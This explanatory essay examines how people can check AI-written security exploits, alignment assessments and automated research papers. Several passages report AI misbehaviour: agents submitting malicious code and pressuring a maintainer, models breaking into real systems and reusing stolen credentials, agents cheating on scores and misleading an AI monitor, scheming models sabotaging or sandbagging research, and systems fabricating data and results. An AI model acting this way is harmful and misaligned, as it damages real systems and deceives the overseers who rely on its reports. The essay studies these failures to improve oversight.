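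It is encouraging that the maintainer resisted both the code and the pressure. But the agent was trying to solve a security exercise, and AISI doesn't know when or whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It may not have tried hard to make the code difficult to recognize. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. AISI's own security team noticed only because data was leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from.

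### Only recognized attacks enter the record

A maintainer can report an attack only after recognizing it. Suppose AI agents submit 100 malicious changes to various projects, and maintainers recognize and reject 10 of them. If the maintainers report those 10 and nobody discovers the other 90, the public record will show that maintainers rejected every known attack, just as it would if they had recognized all 100. AISI's case shows that a maintainer can recognize such an attack, but not how often maintainers do.

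Attacks that somebody recognizes later, such as the xz backdoor, make the record of known attacks slightly more complete, but most of them caused a visible problem or made somebody curious. People may never find a quiet attack that works as intended, or may find it years later and mistake it for an ordinary bug.

More reporting won't fully solve this problem. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of AI misbehaviour across the major companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Systematic logging would give a better count of the incidents that people notice. AISI has decided to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could reveal incidents that people missed at the time. AISI knows more about what to look for than it did before July, but it could still miss kinds of behaviour that nobody has recognized yet.

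### Confirming an exploit by running it

Defenders are in a much better position once somebody suspects an exploit, because they can often run the program on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. For many memory errors, they don't need a complete attack, because a standard tool can detect when the program uses memory wrongly. All 112 reports of Firefox flaws that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 sent to Mozilla turned out to be real.

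Mozilla's early experiments with AI code review produced too many false alarms to be practical, and open-source projects were receiving plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. A person took far longer to check each report than a model took to write it. Better models helped, and so did requiring a test case that reproduced the problem. With that requirement, a reviewer can follow up many weak suspicions without blocking good code whenever something looks odd. Requiring a test case lowers the false alarm rate, but it can't help with a flaw that nobody suspects.

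Confirming a flaw is less reliable when a program breaks its own security rules without any technical fault. A login page can admit somebody it shouldn't while the computer follows its instructions perfectly, so a person has to know who should have been admitted. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect way of checking the model's reports when the flaw is of this kind. Defenders may also need an accurate copy of the surrounding system, since an attack that depends on its settings can fail elsewhere even if the code is unsafe.

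People can also judge many flaws well after a model has pointed them out. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The agreement might have been lower if the contractors had rated the flaws without knowing the model's ratings, but it suggests that most of the reports made sense to them.

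Mythos Preview built two complicated attacks on Linux from known flaws. After several days of checking the attacks, Carlini and colleagues warned that they were not kernel developers and had probably got some details of their explanation wrong. They were still very confident that the attacks worked, because running them gave full control of the machine.

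## Flawed alignment research that passes expert review

Researchers cannot test an AI system's alignment as directly as they can test a suspected exploit, which they can usually confirm or rule out by running it. They have to rely on indirect evidence, and AI systems increasingly produce that evidence. A reviewer could read all of it carefully, find nothing wrong, and still trust a dangerous model.

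### What a safety assessment has to establish

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues define an overall safety assessment as an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. It has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the models given a 1% chance of scheming are schemers. To justify a release, the estimated risk also has to be low.

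Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which people first become convinced that today's agents aren't scheming. Each generation of agents then helps to assess the next, with people doing less of the work each time. If an untrustworthy model is mistakenly cleared, it would join the researchers who assess the next generation.

Researchers measure proxies for alignment, not alignment itself. A team might test whether a model lies under pressure, look inside it for signs of deception, or test a detection method on a weaker model that they have trained to misbehave. Judging how much each result reveals about alignment and combining many uncertain results into one probability are both hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. An auditor can check that the code for an honesty test runs correctly, but will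 find it harder to check that a model that passes will be honest when it matters.

Routine experiments involve similar judgements. An agent that searches for misbehaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read an ambiguous response and which results to present. A reviewer might find each choice reasonable and not notice that together they ruled out the most worrying result.

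### Why reviewers may miss more errors in AI-written research

Human researchers make these mistakes too. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that the errors in AI-written research will be harder to spot:

- **Training for approval.** Training on human verdicts tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** Reviewers know how people go wrong, but an AI agent may go wrong differently. For example, models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text, so a test written by an AI might reveal itself as a test through wording that seems ordinary to a person.
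- **Similar researchers.** Copies of one model share their training and internal numbers, so they probably share blind spots as well.
- **Volume.** A larger body of research leaves less time for each study and contains more hidden connections between studies.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** A method for aligning systems far more capable than people may depend on ideas that no human reviewer can follow.

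Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Nobody disputes that copies of a model resemble one another or that agents write a lot. The claim that AI systems will make arguments humans cannot understand is a prediction about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

A company that knows some of its AI-written papers are wrong, but not which ones, can also protect itself by giving each paper less weight. It would avoid becoming overconfident, but it would waste a lot of work, since a huge number of papers might change its mind no more than a few good ones would. This approach works well against random errors, but much less well when many papers are wrong for the same reason.

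### Ten favourable studies and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Their example has no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose the developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. All ten results are favourable.

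A favourable result is three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, ten such results are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a safe model. If the model was equally likely to be safe or scheming before the studies, the probability that it is scheming is then 1/59,050, or about 0.0017%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case a scheming model gets ten favourable results as often as a safe one does. A safe model gets them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a scheming model, the probability is

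0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5%

The results are now only about ten times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and the probability of scheming is about 9%. This is more than 5,000 times the first estimate, although the results are the same.

| Favourable studies | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming with a 10% chance that the shared theory is false |
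|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.00000003% | 9.1% |

After the fifth study, more studies of the same kind add almost nothing. One more favourable study that is equally informative but doesn't depend on the theory would lower the probability of scheming from 9% to about 3%. The developer could also test the theory. If testing reduced the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 1%.

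An auditor who reads the ten papers one at a time may find no errors, since every experiment could be sound and every conclusion could follow from the theory. But the ten favourable results together raise the probability that the theory is false from 10% to about 18%, because an unbroken run of favourable results is more likely if the studies can't detect scheming.

Giving each paper less weight doesn't solve the problem, because enough papers will outweigh any fixed discount. Suppose the developer distrusts the AI that wrote the papers and assumes that a scheming model would get a favourable result 60% of the time, not 30%. If the developer still treats the studies as independent, its estimate of the probability of scheming falls to 1.7% after ten favourable studies and 0.03% after twenty.

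Nobody knows whether the right figure for the shared theory is 10%, 1% or 50%. Some shared assumptions are easy to list, such as when two papers rely on the same technique to look inside a model. Others are harder to see, and the list can change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at once. A developer could reduce the number of connections to track by asking an AI agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's choice.

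### Corrections that come too late

Experts have often agreed on things that turned out to be false. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned this idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The mistake lasted for decades but did no great harm, and experiments eventually exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with much confidence. In alignment research, a mistake could go unnoticed until the catastrophe that the research was supposed to prevent.

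Smaller failures may come first and serve as warnings. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

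Experience eventually corrected the assessment here, and people were able to deal with the damage. One of the incidents happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. In July, the company had described the incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding this, and that it relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe. The company's own experts had access to the transcripts and still initially misjudged how misaligned the models were.

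As with earlier tests, it is hard to know how well the new ones predict real behavior. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real situations.

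### Research that people can check

Not all alignment research depends on judgements this difficult. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, the aim is to improve a clear metric, such as how often a model cheats.
- In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data. They can settle many disagreements with further experiments or by checking the mathematics.
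- In conceptual research, people can only think about the question and argue. Examples include much of philosophy and long-range forecasting.

Whether work counts as normal science here depends on the available checks, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it qualifies because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can check against metrics, experiments or mathematics. Scientists have a good record of evaluating such work and often reach agreement. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine a model's internals directly and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Companies also want AI to do research in fields such as medicine, so they have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating that research.

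He is more worried about conceptual research, where human experts disagree for decades. He hopes AI systems could first do a lot of experimental work on how to evaluate research. For example, they could test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use AI help to reproduce recent results in that field.

Although their tones differ, Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. He also points out that a mistake in research on making AI more capable usually results in a failed training run, whereas a developer may get no second try after a mistake in a safety assessment. They disagree mainly about how far alignment research can get with ordinary experiments before it depends on judgements that nobody can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that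 experiments alone, without major conceptual advances, could produce AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested AI agents on alignment research with measurable goals. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model.

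Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's results and kept going for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

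Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. For instance, a model that goes from 60% to 90% on a benchmark closes 75% of the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks so that the overall score was zero if any one of them failed to improve. They also kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and had an AI auditor test the trained models in conversations it invented.

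Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the AI auditor found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result, since Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than it. The comparison also favours the agents because each person had one attempt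 and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150.

In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an AI audit of all ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This resembles the plan to have each generation of models help align a stronger one. But the audit tested only for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a model hiding an aim could do well on all of them.

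Overall, the study supports Carlsmith's optimism about research with a clear metric. The agents made real progress, and the hidden benchmark and the larger models make it unlikely that they had just learned to do well on a few particular tests.

### What the scores did not reveal

The agents' methods were supposed to leave the small models' general abilities intact, and Anthropic's summary says they worked "without degrading capabilities". An appendix to the original version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. They still passed the ability check, which could fail a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points, so a reader who saw only the ten passes would not have known about the decline.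 Any one of these drops could have been chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably wasn't. The later version has a more cautious title and claims only that the methods largely preserve general abilities.

The agents also explored less widely than the number of attempts suggests. Of the methods for making models less likely to agree with false beliefs, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, a technique from earlier research. If that technique has a hidden weakness, nearly all of these methods share it, so their successes are far from independent evidence.

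A rising score would have meant much less if people had not chosen the benchmarks. When the agents worked to raise their score on only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests. The study avoided this by having people pick several different benchmarks for each problem, after reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each. An AI system that chose its own metrics could make a mistake at this stage that would affect all later work relying on them.

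An AI monitor later searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the paper reports as best came from these 39 attempts. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor recognized, and the monitor was the same model as the agents it was checking. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

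Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of misbehaviour are too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research. The agents improved scores that people had chosen well. Assessing safety also requires establishing that those are the right scores to improve, which the experiment didn't ask the agents to do.

### When the researcher wants the error missed

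Deliberate sabotage, which Bowkis and colleagues leave out of their argument, would make the problem worse. Some honest mistakes make a safe model look dangerous, but a scheming model would choose errors that support conclusions that serve its goals and that reviewers are likely to miss.

Sabotage also weakens the evidence from the ten studies. In that example, the shared theory was no more likely to be false when the new model was scheming than when it was safe. But if one model does the research on its successor, and the two had similar training, they may well both be scheming, which would make the evidence least reliable when the successor is scheming. Suppose that in half of the cases where the successor is scheming, the researcher is too, and makes favourable results as common as they would be for a safe model. After ten favourable studies, the probability that the successor is scheming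 would still be about 33%.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has hidden on purpose. It can still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the employee is honest. Such reasons are hard to find with a scheming model, because it can behave well whenever it suspects a test, so the review itself has to be good enough to catch deliberate sabotage. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks developers have a better chance of getting safe experimental or mathematical work from a scheming model than safe conceptual work, though he considers relying on such a model dangerous in any case.

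Science's good track record is also less reassuring here, because scientists have rarely had to evaluate work by colleagues who were trying to make the whole field fail. A scheming model doesn't have to submit anything harmful. It could deliberately do worse research than it is capable of, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. Every paper it submitted might be correct, but the auditor would never see the experiments it chose not to suggest.

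There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers would recognize sabotaged research. In a 2026 benchmark of sabotaged research code, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that neither leading AI models nor people assisted by AI reliably caught the sabotage. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them and see whether they notice, but its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

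Developers can also investigate the model that did the research. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this on models trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the test doesn't show that the audit would catch a model trying to conceal its aims.

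## Experimental results that mislead readers

Readers of a scientific paper see a description of an experiment. Before it was written, someone chose a test, prepared the data, wrote the code, ran several versions and decided which results to report. The description can make perfect sense even if one of these steps was faulty, and the fault need not be deliberate. In some studies, AI systems now carry out all of these steps without a person watching.

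In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems from 2025 that take a research question and return a finished paper. The researchers invented the task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. The rule might depend, for instance, on whether the row has exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they knew what an honest result could look like.

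### From the choice of test to the written claim

The systems first had to choose four of 20 datasets to test their methods on. The list gave a best known score for each dataset, which showed how easy that dataset was. An earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), reports that 82% of Agent Laboratory's selections were the first four datasets on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest level 47% of the time when it could see the scores and 18% when it couldn't. Readers of the finished papers would see results on four datasets, but wouldn't learn that there were 16 others or why the system didn't choose them.

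The researchers reversed the correct answer for 20% or 30% of the test examples to find out whether the systems had looked at the test answers. Even a program that had worked out the hidden rule perfectly could then score only 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. It hadn't looked at the test answers but had used a small sample of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. According to Undark (2026), both systems sometimes seemed to analyze invented data while their reports said they had used the original.

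A reader who didn't know about the reversed answers might take the score of 100% for a breakthrough, since the best known score on the task was 80%. That score would at least attract attention. Agent Laboratory once made up a dataset to save time and reported a test score of 66%, which wouldn't have looked suspicious because it was below the limit of 70%. Code can also mislead readers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm.

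The system then decides which of its attempts to write up. Researchers are supposed to make this choice without looking at the test scores, because otherwise they partly select for luck. Suppose a system tries 20 methods that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. If luck affects each method independently, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. A paper that reports only the winner will then appear to show an improvement of nearly three points. The score is real, and anyone who reruns the winner on the same examples may well get it again, but on new examples the method would score about 70%.

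Test scores influenced which attempt The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory chose. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished attempts and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving everything else unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the attempt that did worst in training and validation 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory chose the best attempt 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

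A system can also select for luck by stopping as soon as it gets a good result. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a system that makes up to 50 rounds of changes to a published method, stopping once a version beats the original. They acknowledge that some of its successes may be due to chance and might not carry over to other data.

An AI system can also choose which measure of accuracy to report. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours, and altered the test data so that the two disagreed. In one setting, the same simple method scored 66.6% on the shape measure and 61.6% on the colour measure. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, whether its score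 was the higher or the lower. The researchers found no clear evidence of deliberate manipulation. But a reader who sees only the higher score can't tell whether the system chose it because it was higher or because it was listed first.

The system can also introduce errors when it writes the paper. Beel and colleagues evaluated the original AI Scientist and found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Miyai and colleagues made such errors much less common by having their software convert some of the results into tables. This helps with copying errors, but not with claims in the text that go beyond the results.

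### Invented numbers, unsuitable tests and missing results

These faults leave different traces, so an auditor has to look for them in different places.

| Kind of fault | What a reader of the paper can see | What the records can add |
|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers | Usually nothing, unless the numbers are impossible or contradict one another | Raw output that doesn't match the paper |
| Honest numbers from an unsuitable test | The test, if the paper describes it fully | Often nothing, because the records agree with the paper |
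| True results reported selectively | The results that the author kept | The discarded results, if the system logged them |

Some cases, such as the score of 100% on made-up data, fall between these categories. A program did output that score, so an auditor who compared only the numbers would find that they matched, even though the description of the data was false.

Intent is a poor guide to how misleading a result is. An invented number may be close to the truth, while accurate numbers can reverse a conclusion if the unfavourable half is left out. Reviewers still tend to treat invention as much more serious than omission, as the human reviews of another automated system show.

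### Reading the paper or reading its records

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an AI language model could find these faults by following written rules for each kind. Half of the studies it judged had the fault. It was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of the whole process.

In a balanced set like this, an auditor who tosses a coin, flags every study or flags none will be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy is the average of the recognition rate *r* and the share of sound studies that the auditor passes, 1 − *f*, so *r* − *f* is twice the accuracy minus one. The auditor flagged faulty studies 7.4 percentage points more often than sound ones with only the manuscript, and 63 points more often with the records.

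The earlier version, which has somewhat lower overall accuracy, gives both rates for each of four faults:

| Fault | *r*, paper only | *f*, paper only | *r*, with records | *f*, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of dataset | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Best result selected afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

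The records helped most with detecting test data used in training, where the gap between *r* and *f* rose from −9 to 61 points. An auditor can usually tell from the code whether this happened. But whether a dataset was suitable is a matter of judgement, and even with full records the auditor flagged 42% of the sound choices.

The poor results from manuscripts are partly due to the experiment's design. The systems had never trained on the test data, so the researchers created examples of this fault by changing the code of existing projects and altering the logs to match. If they left the manuscripts unchanged, even an expert could not have found the fault by reading them. Such examples fairly represent faults that leave no trace in the paper, but the experiment didn't measure how many real faults are like this.

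The results with records may be too optimistic for an audit of an untrusted model. The researchers planted faults that were visible in the logs, and the auditor had rules telling it what to look for. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not work on unfamiliar or deliberately hidden faults, especially ones that the logs don't reflect. Real collections of papers also aren't evenly split between faulty and sound ones. If 50 papers in 1,000 had a fault, an auditor with the earlier version's overall detection rate of 78% and false-alarm rate of 30% would flag 324 papers, of which 39 would be faulty.

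No people took part as auditors, so the figures don't tell us how a human expert would have done.

### When people check the code and the data

In a larger trial, reported in *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran an automated research system for 417 hours and published all 166 papers it produced, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Volunteers, most of them doctoral students and all with reviewing experience, wrote 282 usable reviews covering 140 of the papers. In this trial, the reviewers could see the code, logs and raw output, and were told to check each paper's claims against them.

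In 47 reviews (16.7%), the reviewer recorded a formal violation of research integrity. But when an AI model sorted the written comments, it found that 44% of the reviews described at least one failure of this kind. The difference comes mostly from how reviewers classified what they found:

| Failure | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design | 64 | 22 |
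| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or comparisons | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |

The most common failure was faulty design, which includes unfair comparisons and leaving unfavourable runs out of the paper. In about two-thirds of the reviews that mention it, the reviewers recorded no violation, in line with their instructions to distinguish fabrication from ordinary weaknesses. But a company that counted only formal violations would miss many of the faults most likely to mislead a reader who trusts the numbers.

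Tang and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the audit reliably catches the gravest failures. Reviewers who noticed a fabricated result usually reported it as a violation, but nobody knows how many fabricated results reviewers missed. The 47 violations concern 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had only one reviewer who recorded a violation, though some of them had only one reviewer in total. In one case, three people reviewed the same paper and one raised concerns about its records. The ratings were 6, 6 and 4 on a scale where 6 means acceptable.

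Reviewers recorded violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and in 2% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. That may be right, but reviewers also lower their rating when they find a violation, and they may search less thoroughly when a paper impresses them. Either would produce the same pattern, so the well-rated papers could contain more violations than the reviews suggest.

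Miyai and colleagues have some evidence that papers an AI reviewer scores higher can contain more fabrication. Their system wrote 18 papers, and the researchers chose the best ones by reading them alongside the code and results. On one topic, an AI reviewer scored other papers higher than the one they had chosen, but the researchers checked those papers by hand and found more invented numbers and claims. Their risk report also lists misinterpreted results, faulty citations and fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect.

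Reviewers who have worked on a question themselves can know things about it that no set of records would contain. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished studies intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the original studies' authors rejected both of the resulting studies. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a rate. These reviewers were unusually well placed to see where the agents' studies went wrong because they had worked on the same questions. Few auditors have that advantage, and nobody has it for a question that only AI systems have studied.

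### Measuring instruments that were wrong

An experiment that follows an accepted procedure and is fully reported can still mislead readers if its measuring instrument is faulty. AI researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with an agreed way of marking answers. In 2026, OpenAI's audits found faults in two well-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

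SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix 500 real problems in open-source software, using automated tests to check each fix. Software developers screened the problems by hand before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported auditing 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

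OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while earlier exposure makes it look better, so a reader who saw that a model had solved 75% of the problems could not have told which effect was larger.

Because the audit started with failures, it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict, but not ones that are too lenient. When a test accepts a wrong solution, the result looks like a success, so nobody has a reason to check it. Overly lenient tests are also more dangerous than overly strict ones in a benchmark that measures safety.

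Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all of those errors had made the official answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The true effect was probably smaller, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer. In both cases, the organizations that published corrections could examine individual problems and solutions, which readers can't do when a paper reports only a total score.

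These faults were apparently accidental. Experts built both benchmarks, and many people had strong reasons to care whether the scores were right, yet the faults lasted more than a year. An untrusted model that helps write a benchmark could introduce similar faults that would look like ordinary human mistakes.

### What complete records leave unseen

Luo and colleagues recommend that AI systems always hand over their code and logs, which would help a great deal. But such records can be enormous. FARS used about 130 million tokens (short pieces of text) per paper. Reading that much distinct text would take one person more than three years of full-time work. The amount of distinct text is probably much smaller, because models process the same text repeatedly, but it would still be far more than a reviewer could read closely.

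Some faults don't appear in the records of a single study. The researchers ran Agent Laboratory 1,000 times with the datasets in random order and found that it tended to choose the first ones on the list. The log of any one run would have shown a choice of four datasets, perhaps with a plausible reason. Similarly, an auditor can learn from a log which attempt a system selected, but to find out whether the test scores influenced the selection, the auditor may have to change them and run the selection again.

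Logs also omit anything that happened before logging began. If a system tried ten versions of an experiment before the logged project started and nine failed, the project's log could be accurate and still omit those failures. Auditors also have less reason to trust a log if the system they are auditing wrote it or can edit it.

Accurate and complete records can still mislead readers if the experiment was badly chosen. Suppose an AI agent tests whether a new model gives dangerous advice. It writes 1,000 questions, the model refuses to answer any of them, and the agent publishes every question and response. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result implies that the model answers fewer than about 0.3% of questions of this kind. But all of the questions resemble those the developer used to train the model to refuse, and the model would answer the same requests in another form. An auditor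 could check every line of the records and confirm that the experiment happened exactly as described, but to find the fault, they would have to think of the questions that the agent didn't ask.

A better check is to ask whether the result would have differed if the claim were false. Reversing some of the test answers provided this check in the study of coloured shapes, because the researchers knew in advance that no honest score could exceed the limit. In the example of dangerous advice, the auditor could put the same 1,000 questions to a model known to give such advice when people phrase requests differently. If that model also refuses every question, the test doesn't distinguish between the two models. This comparison requires a model with the relevant weakness, though, so auditors can't use it for weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

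## Using other AI systems to help the auditor

An auditor who can't recognize harm in an untrusted model's work could ask another AI system for help. But a system much weaker than the model may miss the same harm, and an equally capable one may also be untrusted, especially if it is a copy of the model or had similar training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can choose between two AI helpers to check all of its model's work. The small one is trustworthy and recognizes 20% of attacks. The large one recognizes 90% if it is honest, but there is a 50% chance that it will cover for the attacker and report nothing. The large helper is the better choice against a single attack, which it has a 45% chance of catching, but the worse choice against a long series, because if it is dishonest it never catches any. The company does best with both. If the helpers' misses are independent,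 together they have a 56% chance of catching a single attack. Even if the large one is dishonest, the small one lets only four attacks through on average before it catches one.

This calculation assumes that the company accepts a helper's verdict without checking it. The company needs to trust a helper less if the helper has to give evidence that the auditor can check.

### Critics that point to a flaw

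An AI critic reads an output and points to possible flaws, which the auditor checks. A dishonest critic can waste the auditor's time with false alarms, but a careful auditor will dismiss most of them. The critic does more damage by not reporting a flaw it has detected. Critics help most when the auditor needs only a hint or when the critic can demonstrate the harm.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticize, so it is unclear whether auditors with AI critics will catch a larger or smaller share of flaws as models improve.

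Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, the review tool Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

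The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Omissions may therefore also work well for an attacker, since they leave a critic no suspicious sentence to point to.

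Pooling the systems also creates a lot of work. The 11 systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Nobody checked how many were right, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The score of 71 also depends on how hard the errors were to find. The models easily found Litvak's first set, so he replaced it with a subtler one. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The planted errors imitated ordinary flaws, and no model was trying to get them past the reviewers.

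If the 11 systems' misses were independent, the share of errors missed by all of them would be the product of their miss rates, or about one in 6,500. The actual share was seven in 100, so some errors were evidently hard for every system.

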